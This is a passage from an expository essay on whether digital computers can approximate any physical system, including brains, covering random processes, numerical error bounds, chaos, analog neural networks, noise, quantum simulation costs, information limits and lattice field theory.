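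A physical device may be no better than a program at distinguishing almost equal magnitudes. According to Dowek (2023), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and non deterministic computation over the real numbers*, if computable real functions are enough to describe nature, then no physical process can distinguish two sufficiently close magnitudes in a finite time. A neuron on the very edge of firing would then have the same limitation as the program.

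### Three standards of success

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considered an objection based on neurons of this sort. A small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so perhaps no digital computer could mimic a nervous system. He replied with the example of a simpler machine, the differential analyser, which represented numbers by continuously varying quantities and so gave slightly inaccurate answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print, but it could give "the right sort of answer". Asked for π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

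If those are the analyser's own probabilities, the example separates three standards that a simulation might have to meet.

| Standard | When a simulation succeeds | What it prints for π |
|---|---|---|
| Same path | Its result is within the permitted error of what the system does on that occasion. | The value that the analyser is about to print |
| Same statistics | Every possible result has the same probability as in the system, to within the permitted error. | One of the five values, drawn at random with the analyser's probabilities |
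| Within the noise | It differs from the system by no more than the system's own runs differ from one another. | 3.14 every time |

Turing conceded that a digital computer could not be expected to follow the same path as a continuous system, but claimed that it could produce the same statistics. A computer that printed 3.14 every time it was asked for pi would be within the continuous machine's range of error, but an interrogator who kept asking would notice that the answer never varied.

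In *Simulating Physics with Computers*, Feynman (1982) was interested in exact simulation, in which the computer does "exactly the same as nature". This is a stricter standard than the approximability thesis requires. Exact simulation would require a finite number of logical operations to account for everything that happens in a finite region of space and time. Current physics apparently does not allow this because it treats space as continuous, so Feynman concluded that if exact simulation is possible, the known laws of physics are wrong.

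The approximability thesis covers every error limit, however small, and claims only that a suitable program exists. It therefore doesn't depend on anyone's purposes, on what people know, or on how much memory they have. These things surely do matter to working scientists. Piccinini thinks that the right degree of accuracy depends largely on what the people building a model want from it, so his verdict on whether Turing machines can approximate every system changes with the standard. The same weather model may be good enough for planning a picnic and useless for landing an aircraft. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly makes success depend on how much people know about the system, on the available methods, memory and time, and on the system's dynamics, which are the only item on this list that matters to the thesis.

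### Random systems

Piccinini's counterexamples include random systems, since no program can predict which path they will take. The usual example is radioactive decay. An observer could watch a sample at regular intervals, writing 1 if any atoms decayed in the interval and 0 if none did. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that if this went on forever, the sequence would be uncomputable with probability one, because almost all infinite sequences are. Any finite part of the sequence is trivially computable by a program that stores it, but nobody could write that program until the observer had recorded that part.

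Piccinini is right on the same-path standard. Uniform approximation, as defined above, requires a function S(x, t) that gives one later state for each starting state and duration. According to the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, two atoms in exactly the same state can decay at different times, so there is no such function for a program to compute.

Defenders of the thesis reply by changing the standard, so that a simulation only has to match the system's statistics. Feynman describes two ways to do this. A program can calculate the probability of every possible outcome, or it can use random numbers to produce outcomes with the right probabilities. Calculating every probability soon takes a lot of computation. If ten particles can each be at any of 100 points, there are 10^20 arrangements, and the program needs a probability for each. A program that produces outcomes at random only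 has to track ten positions at a time.

A program can do this with random bits, which Wolpert provides on an extra, read-only tape. Suppose an atom has a half-life of one hour. Its probability of decaying within the next half hour is about 0.293, or 0.01001… in binary. The program compares random bits with the digits after the point, in order, until a bit differs from its digit. If that bit is 0, the simulated atom decays, and if it is 1, the atom survives. The program needs two bits on average, and the simulated atom has exactly the right chance of decaying.

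The simulated atom and a real one may behave differently in any single run. But measuring the real atom's probability requires repeating the experiment many times, and repeating the simulation as often gives the same frequencies, with the same kind of statistical scatter. Feynman accepted this as a simulation because nature is unpredictable here, and he saw no reason to expect a computer to predict it.

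Dowek describes random laws in a way that fits this reply. The law is a computable function f(x, i), where x is the present state and i is an index that picks out one of the possible outcomes. The law determines the outcome for each i, but not i itself. For continuous quantities, the continuity requirement rules out a simpler definition, on which a law is computable if a program can determine, for any two states x and y, whether y can follow x. A continuous function whose only values are "yes" and "no" never changes its value, so the only laws that would qualify are one on which anything can follow anything and one on which nothing can follow anything.

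A law can be computable even if some of the histories it permits are not. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) gives the example of a noisy detector that can record any sequence of 0s and 1s. Some of those sequences are uncomputable, but the model that generates all possible histories is computable.

An ordinary Turing machine has no random bits, but it can calculate the probabilities without them, given enough time. Adding random bits doesn't allow hypercomputation either. Turing noted that a machine with a random element can do more than a Turing machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that doing more isn't the same as computing more, because nobody can use a random process to obtain the values of a function they have chosen.

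Piccinini assumes the same-path standard, while the reply relies on the same-statistics one. For random systems, the approximability thesis could be true only under the same-statistics standard, which Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation already used. If chance events affect what brains do, a simulated brain would go through a life the person might have led, not necessarily the one they will lead, so it would not reliably predict that person's choices. The simulation would also be hard to check by Feynman's method, because nobody can return a brain to the same starting state and run it again.

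### Differing by no more than the noise

A system can be unpredictable in practice even if its laws are deterministic, and whether it counts as random can depend on how one describes it. Dowek gives an example in which a quantity near zero doubles at each step and the measuring device displays three digits. A reading of 0.000 may be followed by another 0.000 or by 0.001, depending on digits that the device does not show. The sequence of readings is therefore nondeterministic even though the quantity changes deterministically.

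Coin tosses are a more familiar case. Braverman and Cook consider it virtually impossible to simulate a particular toss, because tiny changes in the starting conditions alter the result. But because of the same sensitivity, unavoidable noise gives any toss from high enough up an even chance of heads. A program that outputs one random bit therefore matches the statistics of a fair coin without simulating its motion.

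Other systems are robust: a small random disturbance very probably leaves the result unchanged. For these, a simulation whose errors have no more effect than the noise will usually give the right result, so the choice between standards matters much less. Brains may well be robust in some respects and not in others. If a brain's own noise would make it behave differently on a second run, then a simulation within that noise differs from the brain no more than the two runs would differ from each other. An argument about minds may not need more accuracy than that, although the thesis is that any accuracy is possible. The simulation would probably have to include some noise, or it might be unnaturally regular, like the computer that always prints 3.14.

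Braverman and Cook take the Church–Turing thesis to cover any physical computing device. A counterexample would have to be both hard to simulate and robust to noise. Nobody can use coin tosses to compute a difficult function, for example, because the results depend on disturbances that nobody controls. Braverman and Cook leave open whether any physical system has both properties.

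## Continuous and chaotic systems on a digital machine

Most laws of physics are differential equations, which give the rate at which a system changes in each of its possible states. A Turing machine works in separate steps, so it can only calculate the system's state at a series of closely spaced instants rather than continuously. Whether this amounts to uniform approximation depends on how the errors build up.

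### A leaking membrane

When a neuron receives no input, charge leaks through its membrane and the voltage falls back towards its resting level. Let x be the voltage above rest, as a fraction of its starting value. With a suitable unit of time, such as 10 milliseconds, x′ = −x, so x falls at a rate equal to its current value. The exact solution is x = e^(−t), so x is 0.3679 at t = 1.

Euler's method, the simplest numerical method, treats the rate as constant during each short step. With steps of 0.1, x starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 1, so the first step takes it to 0.9. The rate is then 0.9, and the second step takes x to 0.81. Each step multiplies x by 0.9, so ten steps give 0.9^10, or 0.3487. Shorter steps do better:

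| Steps | Result at t = 1 | Actual error | Guaranteed limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3487 | 0.0192 | 0.0859 |
| 100 | 0.3660 | 0.0018 | 0.0086 |
| 1,000 | 0.3677 | 0.0002 | 0.0009 |

The results are too low because the real leak slows down during each step and the simulated one doesn't. If the voltage started 20 millivolts above rest, the ten-step simulation would end about 0.4 millivolts too low.

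### A guarantee for every error limit

The last column of the table comes from a general bound, which Mirzaei (2024), in *Numerical Solution of ODEs*, derives for any law x′ = f(x) that meets the Lipschitz condition. This requires a number L such that, for any two states x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|

If two states differ by a small amount, their rates of change differ by at most L times that amount. For the membrane, L is 1.

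Each step of length h affects the error in two ways. It adds a new error of at most Mh²/2, where M is the largest size of x″, the rate at which the rate itself changes. It also multiplies the existing error by at most 1 + hL, because the simulated state and the true state change at slightly different rates. Over a duration T, starting with an error of δ, this adds up to

error ≤ e^(LT) δ + (e^(LT) − 1) hM / 2L

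For the membrane, with an exact starting value and T = 1, the bound is about 0.859h, so 860 steps are enough to guarantee an error below 0.001. The actual error would be about 0.0002, because the leak shrinks earlier errors, while the bound allows for them to grow.

This makes the approximation uniform, meaning that the same program works for every duration and permitted error. The program can work out L and M in advance because they depend on the law and on the range of states the system can reach. Given a duration and a permitted error, it then calculates how short the steps must be and how accurately it needs the starting state. Rounding adds error at each step, but the program can make this as small as necessary by keeping more digits.

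Without the Lipschitz condition, a law may not determine what happens next. Mirzaei's example is x′ = 2√x, starting from x = 0. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, so no value of L is large enough. Staying at 0 forever satisfies the equation, and so does x = t². Some equations that fail the condition have computable rates of change but no computable solution, according to *The complexity of computing in continuous time* (2024). Newton's law of gravitation fails the condition when two point masses collide. The usual equations for a neuron's voltage satisfy it, since the quantities in them stay within a limited range.

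The guarantee does not limit the time or memory needed to compute a solution. Kawamura (2010), in *Lipschitz Continuous Ordinary Differential Equations are Polynomial-Space Complete*, constructed equations that meet the condition and have easily computed rates. Their solutions between t = 0 and t = 1 are still as hard to compute as any problem a Turing machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe that some problems of this kind take exponential time.

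### How chaos uses up digits

The factor e^(LT) in the bound greatly overestimates how errors grow in a leaking membrane, but in chaotic systems errors do grow exponentially. The simplest example is the doubling map, which takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so 0.1011 becomes 1.011, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.011. Each step removes the first bit after the point, so after 100 steps the first ten bits of the result are bits 101 to 110 of the starting number. To predict them, a program needs about 110 bits of the starting number.

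In other chaotic systems, a small error grows on average like e^(λt), where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. To keep the final error below ε, the starting error must be below εe^(−λt). Taking logarithms gives the number of bits:

bits needed ≈ log₂(1/ε) + λt / ln 2

For the doubling map, λ is ln 2 per step, so the second term is one bit per step.

*Computational Complexity of Iterated Maps on the Interval* (Spandl, 2010) proves that this is the right rate for a broad class of one-dimensional maps. Spandl's algorithm stores an upper bound on the error along with each value. It begins with one bit of precision and, whenever the bound becomes too large, starts again with one more bit. If the bound is on the absolute error, the algorithm finishes for every starting number, number of steps and permitted error, so a single program approximates the map uniformly even if the map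 is chaotic.

The same thing happens in continuous time with the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection in a fluid. In *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, Corless (2025) solved them twice from the same starting state, with error tolerances of 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹. At t = 50, x was 2.04 in the first run and −3.41 in the second, and the runs did not agree on a single digit of any of the three variables. The Lyapunov exponent is about 0.905, so a computed solution loses roughly 0.39 decimal digits of accuracy per unit of time. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 digits and should lose them all by about t = 41. *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014) reports that, in practice, different standard methods often agree only up to about t = 30.

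Carrying more digits keeps the calculation accurate for longer. Liao and Wang (2013), in *On the mathematically reliable long-term simulation of chaos of Lorenz equation*, followed one trajectory to t = 10,000 and found x = −15.8173. The rule predicts a loss of about 3,930 digits over that time, and they used 4,180. A second run with 4,515 digits confirmed the result. Euler's method would have needed an impossible number of steps at this precision, so they used a much more accurate formula with thousands of terms per step. The run took 1,200 processors about nine days, according to *A Self-Adaptive Algorithm of the Clean Numerical Simulation (CNS) for Chaos* (2023). That is a lot of computing for three variables, but the number of digits needed grows only in proportion to the duration, even though the errors grow exponentially.

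### Calculating a path and forecasting one

Piccinini observes that a simulation of a chaotic system soon diverges from the real one, which is true when the simulation is used as a forecast. If someone measures the state of a Lorenz system to within a millionth of a unit, the forecast's error will reach a whole unit after about 15 units of time, however good the computer is. Measuring a thousand times more accurately delays this by less than eight units of time.

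But the measurement limits the forecast. Given more digits of the starting state, the same program could forecast further ahead. Under the approximability thesis, the program can have as many digits as it needs, whether or not anyone could measure them. Chaos therefore makes approximation harder but not impossible, and Piccinini's observation does not refute the thesis.

One could object that the extra digits do not exist. The temperature of a layer of air is an average over molecules, so it has no meaning to 4,180 digits, and tiny outside influences would change the air's motion long before those digits mattered. Corless remarks that a useful model can't be sensitive to trucks passing the laboratory or to changes in the atmosphere of Jupiter. The objection is a good reason not to treat the Lorenz equations as an exact description of real air. To follow real air that closely, a simulation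 would have to include the molecules and the outside influences, and whether a Turing machine could do that depends on the physics of molecules, including quantum mechanics.

If a brain's activity is chaotic, nobody will be able to forecast it in detail for long, even with much better measurements than we can make now. A program could still calculate what the equations imply for any starting state it is given.

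### Reproducing typical behaviour

Climate scientists and chemists want averages and probabilities for a chaotic system, and rarely need its exact path. A simulation can often get these statistics right even after it stops following the true path. Corless's two Lorenz runs look the same when plotted, although they give completely different positions for the system at t = 50.

Corless explains that each run exactly solves a slightly different equation, x′ = f(x) + r(t), where r is a small disturbance. Substituting the computed solution back into the original equation gives the size of r, which was at most 0.00016 in the first run and 0.00002 in the second. Disturbances this small barely change the system's long-run statistics. Otherwise the equations could not describe any real device, since every real device is slightly disturbed. Corless adds that nobody has fully explained why long simulations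 usually get the statistics right.

Sometimes a numerical method produces apparent chaos that isn't in the model being simulated. In a simple model of a star moving through a galaxy, Corless found that time steps of about 1.18 and 1.27 gave regular motion, but steps of about 1.23 gave this false chaos. The error showed in the energy, which should have stayed constant but varied by as much as twice its starting value.

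Limited precision can also ruin a simulation's statistics. Single precision, a standard 32-bit format that keeps 24 significant bits, can represent about 1.07 billion numbers from 0 to 1. In *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026) applied the doubling map to all of them and found that every one had reached zero after 149 steps. Doubling is exact in binary, so the cause was not rounding error but the numbers running out of digits. For almost every real starting number, the map keeps visiting all parts of the interval.

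They also tested the map x → 4x(1 − x), in which rounding merges paths that should stay separate. After 100 steps, fewer than a million of the billion numbers were still reachable. The simulated statistics were most accurate after 95 steps, and their error eventually grew about 200-fold. Running such a simulation longer can therefore make its averages less accurate, and many short runs may do better than one long one. A Turing machine can avoid the problem by increasing its precision as it runs, as Spandl's algorithm does, but software with a fixed number format cannot.

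### Shadowing

A computed path that has drifted away from the true one may still lie close to a different true path that starts from a slightly different state. Mathematicians call this shadowing. It is easiest to see in the doubling map. If each computed step is off by at most δ, we can construct an exact path by starting at the last computed number and working backwards, each time choosing the exact predecessor that is closer to the computed one. Going backwards halves distances, so the exact path stays within δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ of the computed one at every step.

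Where a shadow exists, the simulation shows something the system could really do. For a simulated brain, this would be the activity of a brain that had started in a very slightly different state, rather than the activity of the original brain, so shadowing does not meet the same-path standard.

Mathematicians have proved that long shadows exist for hyperbolic systems, in which the directions where errors grow stay clearly separate from those where they shrink. Most chaotic systems of interest to physicists are not hyperbolic, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science* (2020). In some, the number of directions in which errors grow changes along the path, and shadows may then last only a short time. In *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems*, Hayes describes shadows that stay close to a computed path for a long time and then end in what he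 calls a glitch. For turbulent flow, *Spatial symmetry invariance of three-dimensional Navier-Stokes turbulence* (2026) reports that there is no practical way to find shadows.

The true path that shadows a computed one can also be atypical, so shadowing alone cannot show that a simulation's statistics are right. Corless proved that every computed path of one chaotic map, which sends x to the fractional part of 1/x, stays close to a true path for all time. But every computed path eventually repeats, because the number format has only finitely many values, while almost no true path does. When the doubling map runs in single precision, each computed path is an exact path, and all of them end at zero.

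### Machines with exact real numbers

If approximation uses up digits, a machine with infinitely many digits might compute more than a Turing machine. The machines of Blum, Shub and Smale can do this with a constant that encodes the answers to the halting problem. The constant's nth bit is 1 if the nth program in an ordered list of all programs halts, and 0 if it doesn't. To determine whether program n halts, the machine applies the doubling map n − 1 times and reads the first bit by testing whether the result is at least 1/2.

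In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag obtained similar results with neural networks. Each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and outputs the total, except that totals below 0 become 0 and totals above 1 become 1. If all the weights are fractions, the networks can compute only what Turing machines can. If the weights can be any real numbers, then any function from strings to strings can be computed by some network given enough time, even if no Turing machine can compute it.

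A weight can store answers as base-4 digits, with 3 for "yes" and 1 for "no". For example, "yes, no, yes" becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is 0.859375. To read the first answer, a unit multiplies the weight by 4 and subtracts 2, then cuts the result, 1.4375, down to 1, meaning "yes". The network then multiplies the weight by 4 and subtracts the digit it has just read, 3. This leaves 0.4375, or 0.13 in base 4, so the next answer is now in first place. Because the code uses only 1 and 3, numbers that begin with different digits are at least 1/4 apart, so the unit never has to distinguish between almost equal values.

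A Turing machine could do all of the network's arithmetic, so the extra power comes entirely from the infinite string of digits in the weight. Someone would already have to know the answers to set those digits, unless nature happened to supply them. Almost all real numbers are uncomputable, so if the strength of a synapse is a real number, it is probably uncomputable too. But a string of digits that encodes nothing in particular would not help solve the halting problem.

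Such a network would not refute the approximability thesis either. Its weights are part of its starting state, and a program given enough digits of them could simulate the network for any number of steps. The program would get the answers from those digits, just as the network gets them from its weights.

### How noise removes the extra power

Reading each answer multiplies any error in the stored number by 4. If the weight is off by one part in a million, the error is larger than 1 after ten readings, and the remaining digits are useless. Reading the thousandth answer would require a weight accurate to about one part in 10^602.

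In 1998, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise during the calculation reduces analog networks of this kind to the power of finite automata. These machines have a fixed amount of memory and no tape, so they are weaker than Turing machines.

In *Space-Bounded Church-Turing Thesis and Computational Tractability of Closed Systems*, Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2015) generalise the idea by measuring how much information a system can carry from one moment to the next. If a quantity varies between 0 and 1 and noise blurs it by about ε, it has roughly 1/ε distinguishable values, so it can carry about log₂(1/ε) bits. With noise of one part in a million, that is about 20 bits. A million such quantities, each with its own noise, could carry about 20 million bits, which is still finite. Braverman and colleagues conjecture that a physical system can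 compute only what a Turing machine with comparable memory can, even if the system runs forever.

Part of the support for this is a theorem about long-run statistics, from work that includes Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*. Some noiseless systems follow computable rules but settle into patterns whose statistics no Turing machine can compute. Adding any amount of random noise of a standard kind makes the long-run statistics computable, provided the system's possible states form a bounded (strictly, compact) space. The uncomputable examples depend on structure at ever finer scales, which the noise destroys.

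Digital computers work despite noise because their 0s and 1s are different enough to distinguish reliably. Braverman and colleagues also mention a continuous system that can act as a universal computer despite noise, but it needs unlimited room, which a brain doesn't have, to provide infinitely many distinguishable states.

### Are brains too analog to simulate?

Continuity alone does not prevent a digital computer from simulating a brain, though people sometimes argue that it does because voltages and chemical concentrations vary continuously while a computer has only discrete states. A digital program can follow the membrane voltage, for example, to any precision. If the brain's equations meet the Lipschitz condition, a program can solve them all together to any precision, and chaos would only increase the number of digits required.

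Brains are warm and noisy. The channels that let charge through a neuron's membrane open and close at random, for example, which constantly disturbs the voltage. A brain could not reliably store anything in digits smaller than these disturbances. The argument would be stronger if what a brain does depended instead on the exact values of its quantities, to infinitely many digits.

Very small differences might still affect behaviour, because chaos can amplify them. The brain would then be magnifying noise, and a program with random bits could reproduce the statistics of its behaviour if it could compute the noise's probabilities, though it could not predict the particular outcome. To rule out digital simulation of brains, a defender of the analog argument would have to show that some quantity in the brain is unaffected by the noise, or that the laws governing the brain are uncomputable.

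## Quantum mechanics and limits on information

Brains are made of atoms, which obey quantum mechanics. A Turing machine can simulate any quantum system with finitely many energy levels if it can compute the system's Hamiltonian, but the calculation may take an enormous amount of time.

### Simulating two-level systems

The simplest quantum system has two levels, like an atom that is either excited or unexcited. Physicists call it a qubit. Its state is α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers called amplitudes. A measurement gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², so the two squares add up to 1.

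Two qubits have four amplitudes, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11, and n qubits have 2^n. To simulate them, a classical program stores the whole list and updates it in small steps. In a short time h, the amplitude ψ_x for the string x changes by about

−(ih/ħ) Σ_y H_xy ψ_y

where the sum runs over all strings y, and the number H_xy comes from the Hamiltonian. At the end, the program squares the sizes of the amplitudes to get the probability of each result. It can print these probabilities or use random bits to draw one result.

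For example, suppose a single qubit obeys α′ = −β and β′ = α, starting from α = 1 and β = 0. Euler's method with steps of 0.1 gives α = 1 and β = 0.1 after one step, then α = 0.99 and β = 0.2 after two. After ten steps, α² is 0.326 and β² is 0.779. They add up to 1.105 because each step slightly lengthens the state vector. Dividing β² by this total gives a probability of 0.705 for the result 1. The exact value is 0.7081, and a hundred steps of 0.01 give 0.7080.

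The equation for the amplitudes is linear, so it meets the Lipschitz condition, and one program can calculate how short the time steps must be for any duration and permitted error. A small error in the starting amplitudes also stays small, unlike in a chaotic classical system, because the exact evolution of a closed quantum system keeps the distance between any two states constant.

The difficulty is the length of the list:

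| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory at 8 bytes per amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 8.6 × 10^9 | 69 gigabytes |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 9 million gigabytes |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10^90 | 1.6 × 10^82 gigabytes |

Each extra qubit doubles the memory needed to store the amplitudes that describe a quantum state. According to *Large-Scale Quantum Circuit Simulation on an Exascale System for QPU Benchmarking* (2026), one chip of the JUPITER supercomputer can hold the amplitudes of 34 qubits, while 48 qubits take 16,384 chips. *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) describes a program that can simulate 50 qubits on 4,096 of the machine's nodes. Nobody will ever store the amplitudes for 300 qubits, which far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). But there are finitely many amplitudes and each update is ordinary arithmetic, so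 a Turing machine, with its unlimited tape, can do the calculation.

### Summing over paths

A program can avoid storing the list by using a method that goes back to Feynman. The amplitude for getting from one state to another is the sum of the amplitudes of all the paths between them, and each path's amplitude is the product of the amplitudes of its steps.

One quantum operation turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If a qubit starts as 0 and undergoes this operation twice, two paths lead to 1. The path 0→0→1 has amplitude 1/√2 × 1/√2 = 1/2, and 0→1→1 has amplitude 1/√2 × (−1/√2) = −1/2, so they cancel. The two paths to 0 each have amplitude 1/2, which add up to 1, so the qubit always returns to 0.

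With 50 qubits and ten steps, a path passes through nine intermediate strings of 50 bits each, so the program needs 450 bits to write down one path, plus some room for a running total. It adds the path's amplitude to the total, erases the path and moves to the next. There may be as many as 2^450 paths, or about 3 × 10^135, while the other method makes ten passes through a list of 10^15 amplitudes. Summing over paths therefore needs far less memory, but it doesn't save time and can take much longer.

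### The extended Church–Turing thesis

The extended Church–Turing thesis is that a probabilistic Turing machine can simulate any physical computing process with at most a polynomial increase in time. If the process takes t steps, the simulation might take t² or t⁵ steps, but not 2^t. Both methods above take exponential time, and nobody knows a general method that avoids this.

Quantum computers will probably refute the extended, or efficient, version of the thesis. In 1994 Peter Shor found a way for them to factor whole numbers in polynomial time, which no known program for an ordinary computer can do. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) reports that most experts expect this version to be false.

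It is hard to prove that quantum computers can solve some problems in polynomial time that ordinary computers cannot. One reason is that, as the path method shows, anything a quantum computer can do in polynomial time, an ordinary computer can do with polynomial memory. Such a proof would therefore also show that ordinary computers need more than polynomial time for some problems they can solve with polynomial memory. In 2015 Braverman and colleagues listed this as something computer scientists believe but have not proved.

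The approximability thesis sets no limit on computing time, so a fast quantum computer would not refute it. Stannett (2008), in *The Computational Status of Physics*, calls a machine "super-Turing" if it computes the same functions as a Turing machine but possibly faster, and "hypercomputational" if it computes functions that no Turing machine can. Quantum computers appear to be super-Turing but are not hypercomputational. If brains relied on quantum computation, an ordinary computer might need longer than the age of the universe to simulate a second of thought, but it could still do so in principle.

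### How much information a system can hold

A qubit's amplitudes vary continuously, so specifying its state exactly can take infinitely many digits. Timpson (2006), in *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*, distinguishes the information needed to specify the state from the information that someone can get out of the qubit. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that no measurement can extract more than one bit per qubit.

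Suppose someone prepared a qubit so that its probability of giving 1 was a number whose digits encoded the answers to the halting problem. Measuring it would give a single 0 or 1. Estimating the probability would require many qubits prepared in the same way, and each further decimal digit would require about a hundred times as many. The thousandth digit would require roughly 10^2000 qubits. Nobody could make them by copying the first one, because quantum mechanics does not allow an unknown state to be copied.

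Some people argue from such limits that every finite system must be computable. If a system of limited size and energy has only finitely many distinguishable states, then its state cannot encode infinitely many digits, and a Turing machine has enough tape to describe any state the system can be in.

The best-known limit of this sort is the Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981. If a spherical system has diameter D and total energy E, the number N of its distinguishable states satisfies

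ln N ≤ πDE / ħc

A brain can be treated as a ball with a mass of 1.5 kilograms and a radius of 6.7 centimetres, which gives it a diameter of 0.134 metres and a volume of about 1.26 litres. Its energy, from E = mc², is 1.35 × 10^17 joules, and ħc is 3.16 × 10^−26 joule-metres. This gives ln N ≤ 1.8 × 10^42. Dividing by ln 2 gives a limit of about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

The actual number for a brain must be far smaller, because nearly all of that energy is in the mass of atomic nuclei. The thermodynamic entropy of 1.5 kilograms of water is only about 6 × 10^26 bits. Black holes do reach the bound.

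Borsten and Kim point out that classical physics without gravity has no such limit, since a computer that ran out of memory could always build smaller memory in the same space. They also consider two ways to exceed the bound. If there were enough kinds of particle, a gas containing all of them could hold more information than the bound allows. Or a computer could store a long string of digits in the exact value of a field that takes little energy to change.

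In both cases they rely on "swampland" conjectures, proposals about what any workable theory of quantum gravity must be like. One of these limits the number of kinds of particle, and another limits how far the field's value can change. For the field, they also need a limit on how precisely anyone can measure its value, which they get by assuming the Bekenstein bound. They give a rough argument from gravity for the bound, but because they assume it, the field case adds little independent support for it.

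### From finitely many states to a computable law

Even if the bound is right, a system with finitely many states need not follow a computable law. Imagine boxes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each containing a lamp. After one second, the lamp in box n is on if the nth program in a list of all programs halts, and off if it doesn't. Each box has only two distinguishable states, and for each box there is a trivial program that predicts its lamp correctly. But no single program can predict the lamp in every box from the box's number, because that program would solve the halting problem.

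Each box on its own satisfies the approximability thesis for the same trivial reason that a lookup table does. The thesis rules out a world with such boxes only if it requires a single program that also takes a description of the system as input.

Random systems raise another difficulty. Suppose an atom's chance of decaying within an hour were an uncomputable number. Unless someone supplied the digits of that number as data, no program could calculate it to arbitrary precision, so the atom would violate the thesis even though it has only two distinguishable states, decayed and undecayed.

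The case for computability therefore depends mainly on what the physical laws are like, and the known laws support it. One formula gives the Hamiltonian of any collection of electrons and nuclei from their numbers, masses and charges, so a single program can set up the calculation for a water molecule, a protein or, with enough tape, a brain. A limit on the number of states would also help, because it would make the list of amplitudes finite and give a brain the finite-dimensional state space that Deutsch's proof about perfect simulation assumed.

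### Memory and long-run prediction

Limits on information are more useful for predicting how a system behaves in the long run. Braverman and colleagues measure a system's memory by the information it can carry from one moment to the next. The precise form of their conjecture, the space-bounded Church–Turing thesis, is that a system with s bits of memory can perform only computations that a Turing machine can do with memory polynomial in s, however long the system runs.

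A deterministic digital computer with s bits of memory has at most 2^s states, so within 2^s steps it either stops or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. Braverman and colleagues extend this idea to physical systems in general. They assert that a Turing machine can calculate a system's long-run statistics to n bits of precision using memory polynomial in s + log n.

They proved a version of this for systems that satisfy several assumptions:

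- The system is closed, and it changes in discrete steps.
- Its states form a bounded space with a fixed number of dimensions.
- Gaussian noise of size ε disturbs it at every step.
- Its rule is very smooth (analytic), and a program can compute the rule using little memory.

The proof divides the state space into pieces about as wide as the noise, ε. On each piece, about n numbers describe the probabilities of the states, which makes roughly n/ε numbers in one dimension. One step of the system multiplies this list by a fixed matrix. The noise gradually erases the effect of the starting state, so multiplying by the matrix enough times gives the long-run statistics. The program saves memory by recalculating entries as needed instead of storing them all.

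The assumptions about the noise and the rule matter because, as Braverman and colleagues note, a system with little memory can still be hard to simulate if its noise is hard to compute. The atom with the uncomputable chance of decay is an extreme case. Brains are not closed either, and have a great many dimensions, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. The broader thesis would cover a brain together with enough of its surroundings. Braverman and colleagues think this thesis has a good chance of holding under quantum mechanics, because quantum computers with polynomial memory can solve only the problems that ordinary computers with polynomial memory can.

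### Fields on a lattice

The Standard Model describes particles as disturbances in fields. A field has a value at every point in space, so no finite list of amplitudes describes it exactly. Physicists instead use a lattice, a grid of points in a finite box, and repeat the calculation with smaller and smaller spacings. This works very well for the strong force, which holds nuclei together. To show that it gives uniform approximation, physicists would have to prove that the results approach a well-defined theory and find a computable upper bound on the error at each spacing.

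Mathematicians long lacked a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, though theories of this type describe every force except gravity (*Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons, 2026). In autumn 2026, OpenAI used AI to produce one. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes how a committee of physicists examined the proof. The original formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

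That proof concerns "pure" Yang–Mills theory, which has fields for the forces but no electrons or quarks. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, OpenAI's wider result concerns the theory of quarks and the strong force, as well as ways of completing the Standard Model. On 25 November the committee released the remaining material, which it had not yet assessed. Even for pure Yang–Mills theory, a proof of existence does not by itself establish how fine a program's lattice must be for a given error.

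### The problem of handedness

The weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. Theories with this property are called chiral, and for half a century the property kept anyone from putting the Standard Model on a lattice.

In the simplest lattice equations, a particle's momentum p appears as sin(ap)/a, where a is the lattice spacing. This is close to p when ap is small, but it is zero at p = π/a as well as at p = 0, so the lattice has an unwanted second particle. In four dimensions there are sixteen particles, fifteen of them unwanted. Eight are left-handed and eight are right-handed, which cancels the difference between left and right. Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that, under mild assumptions, no lattice equation can remove the extra particles while keeping the usual condition on handedness.

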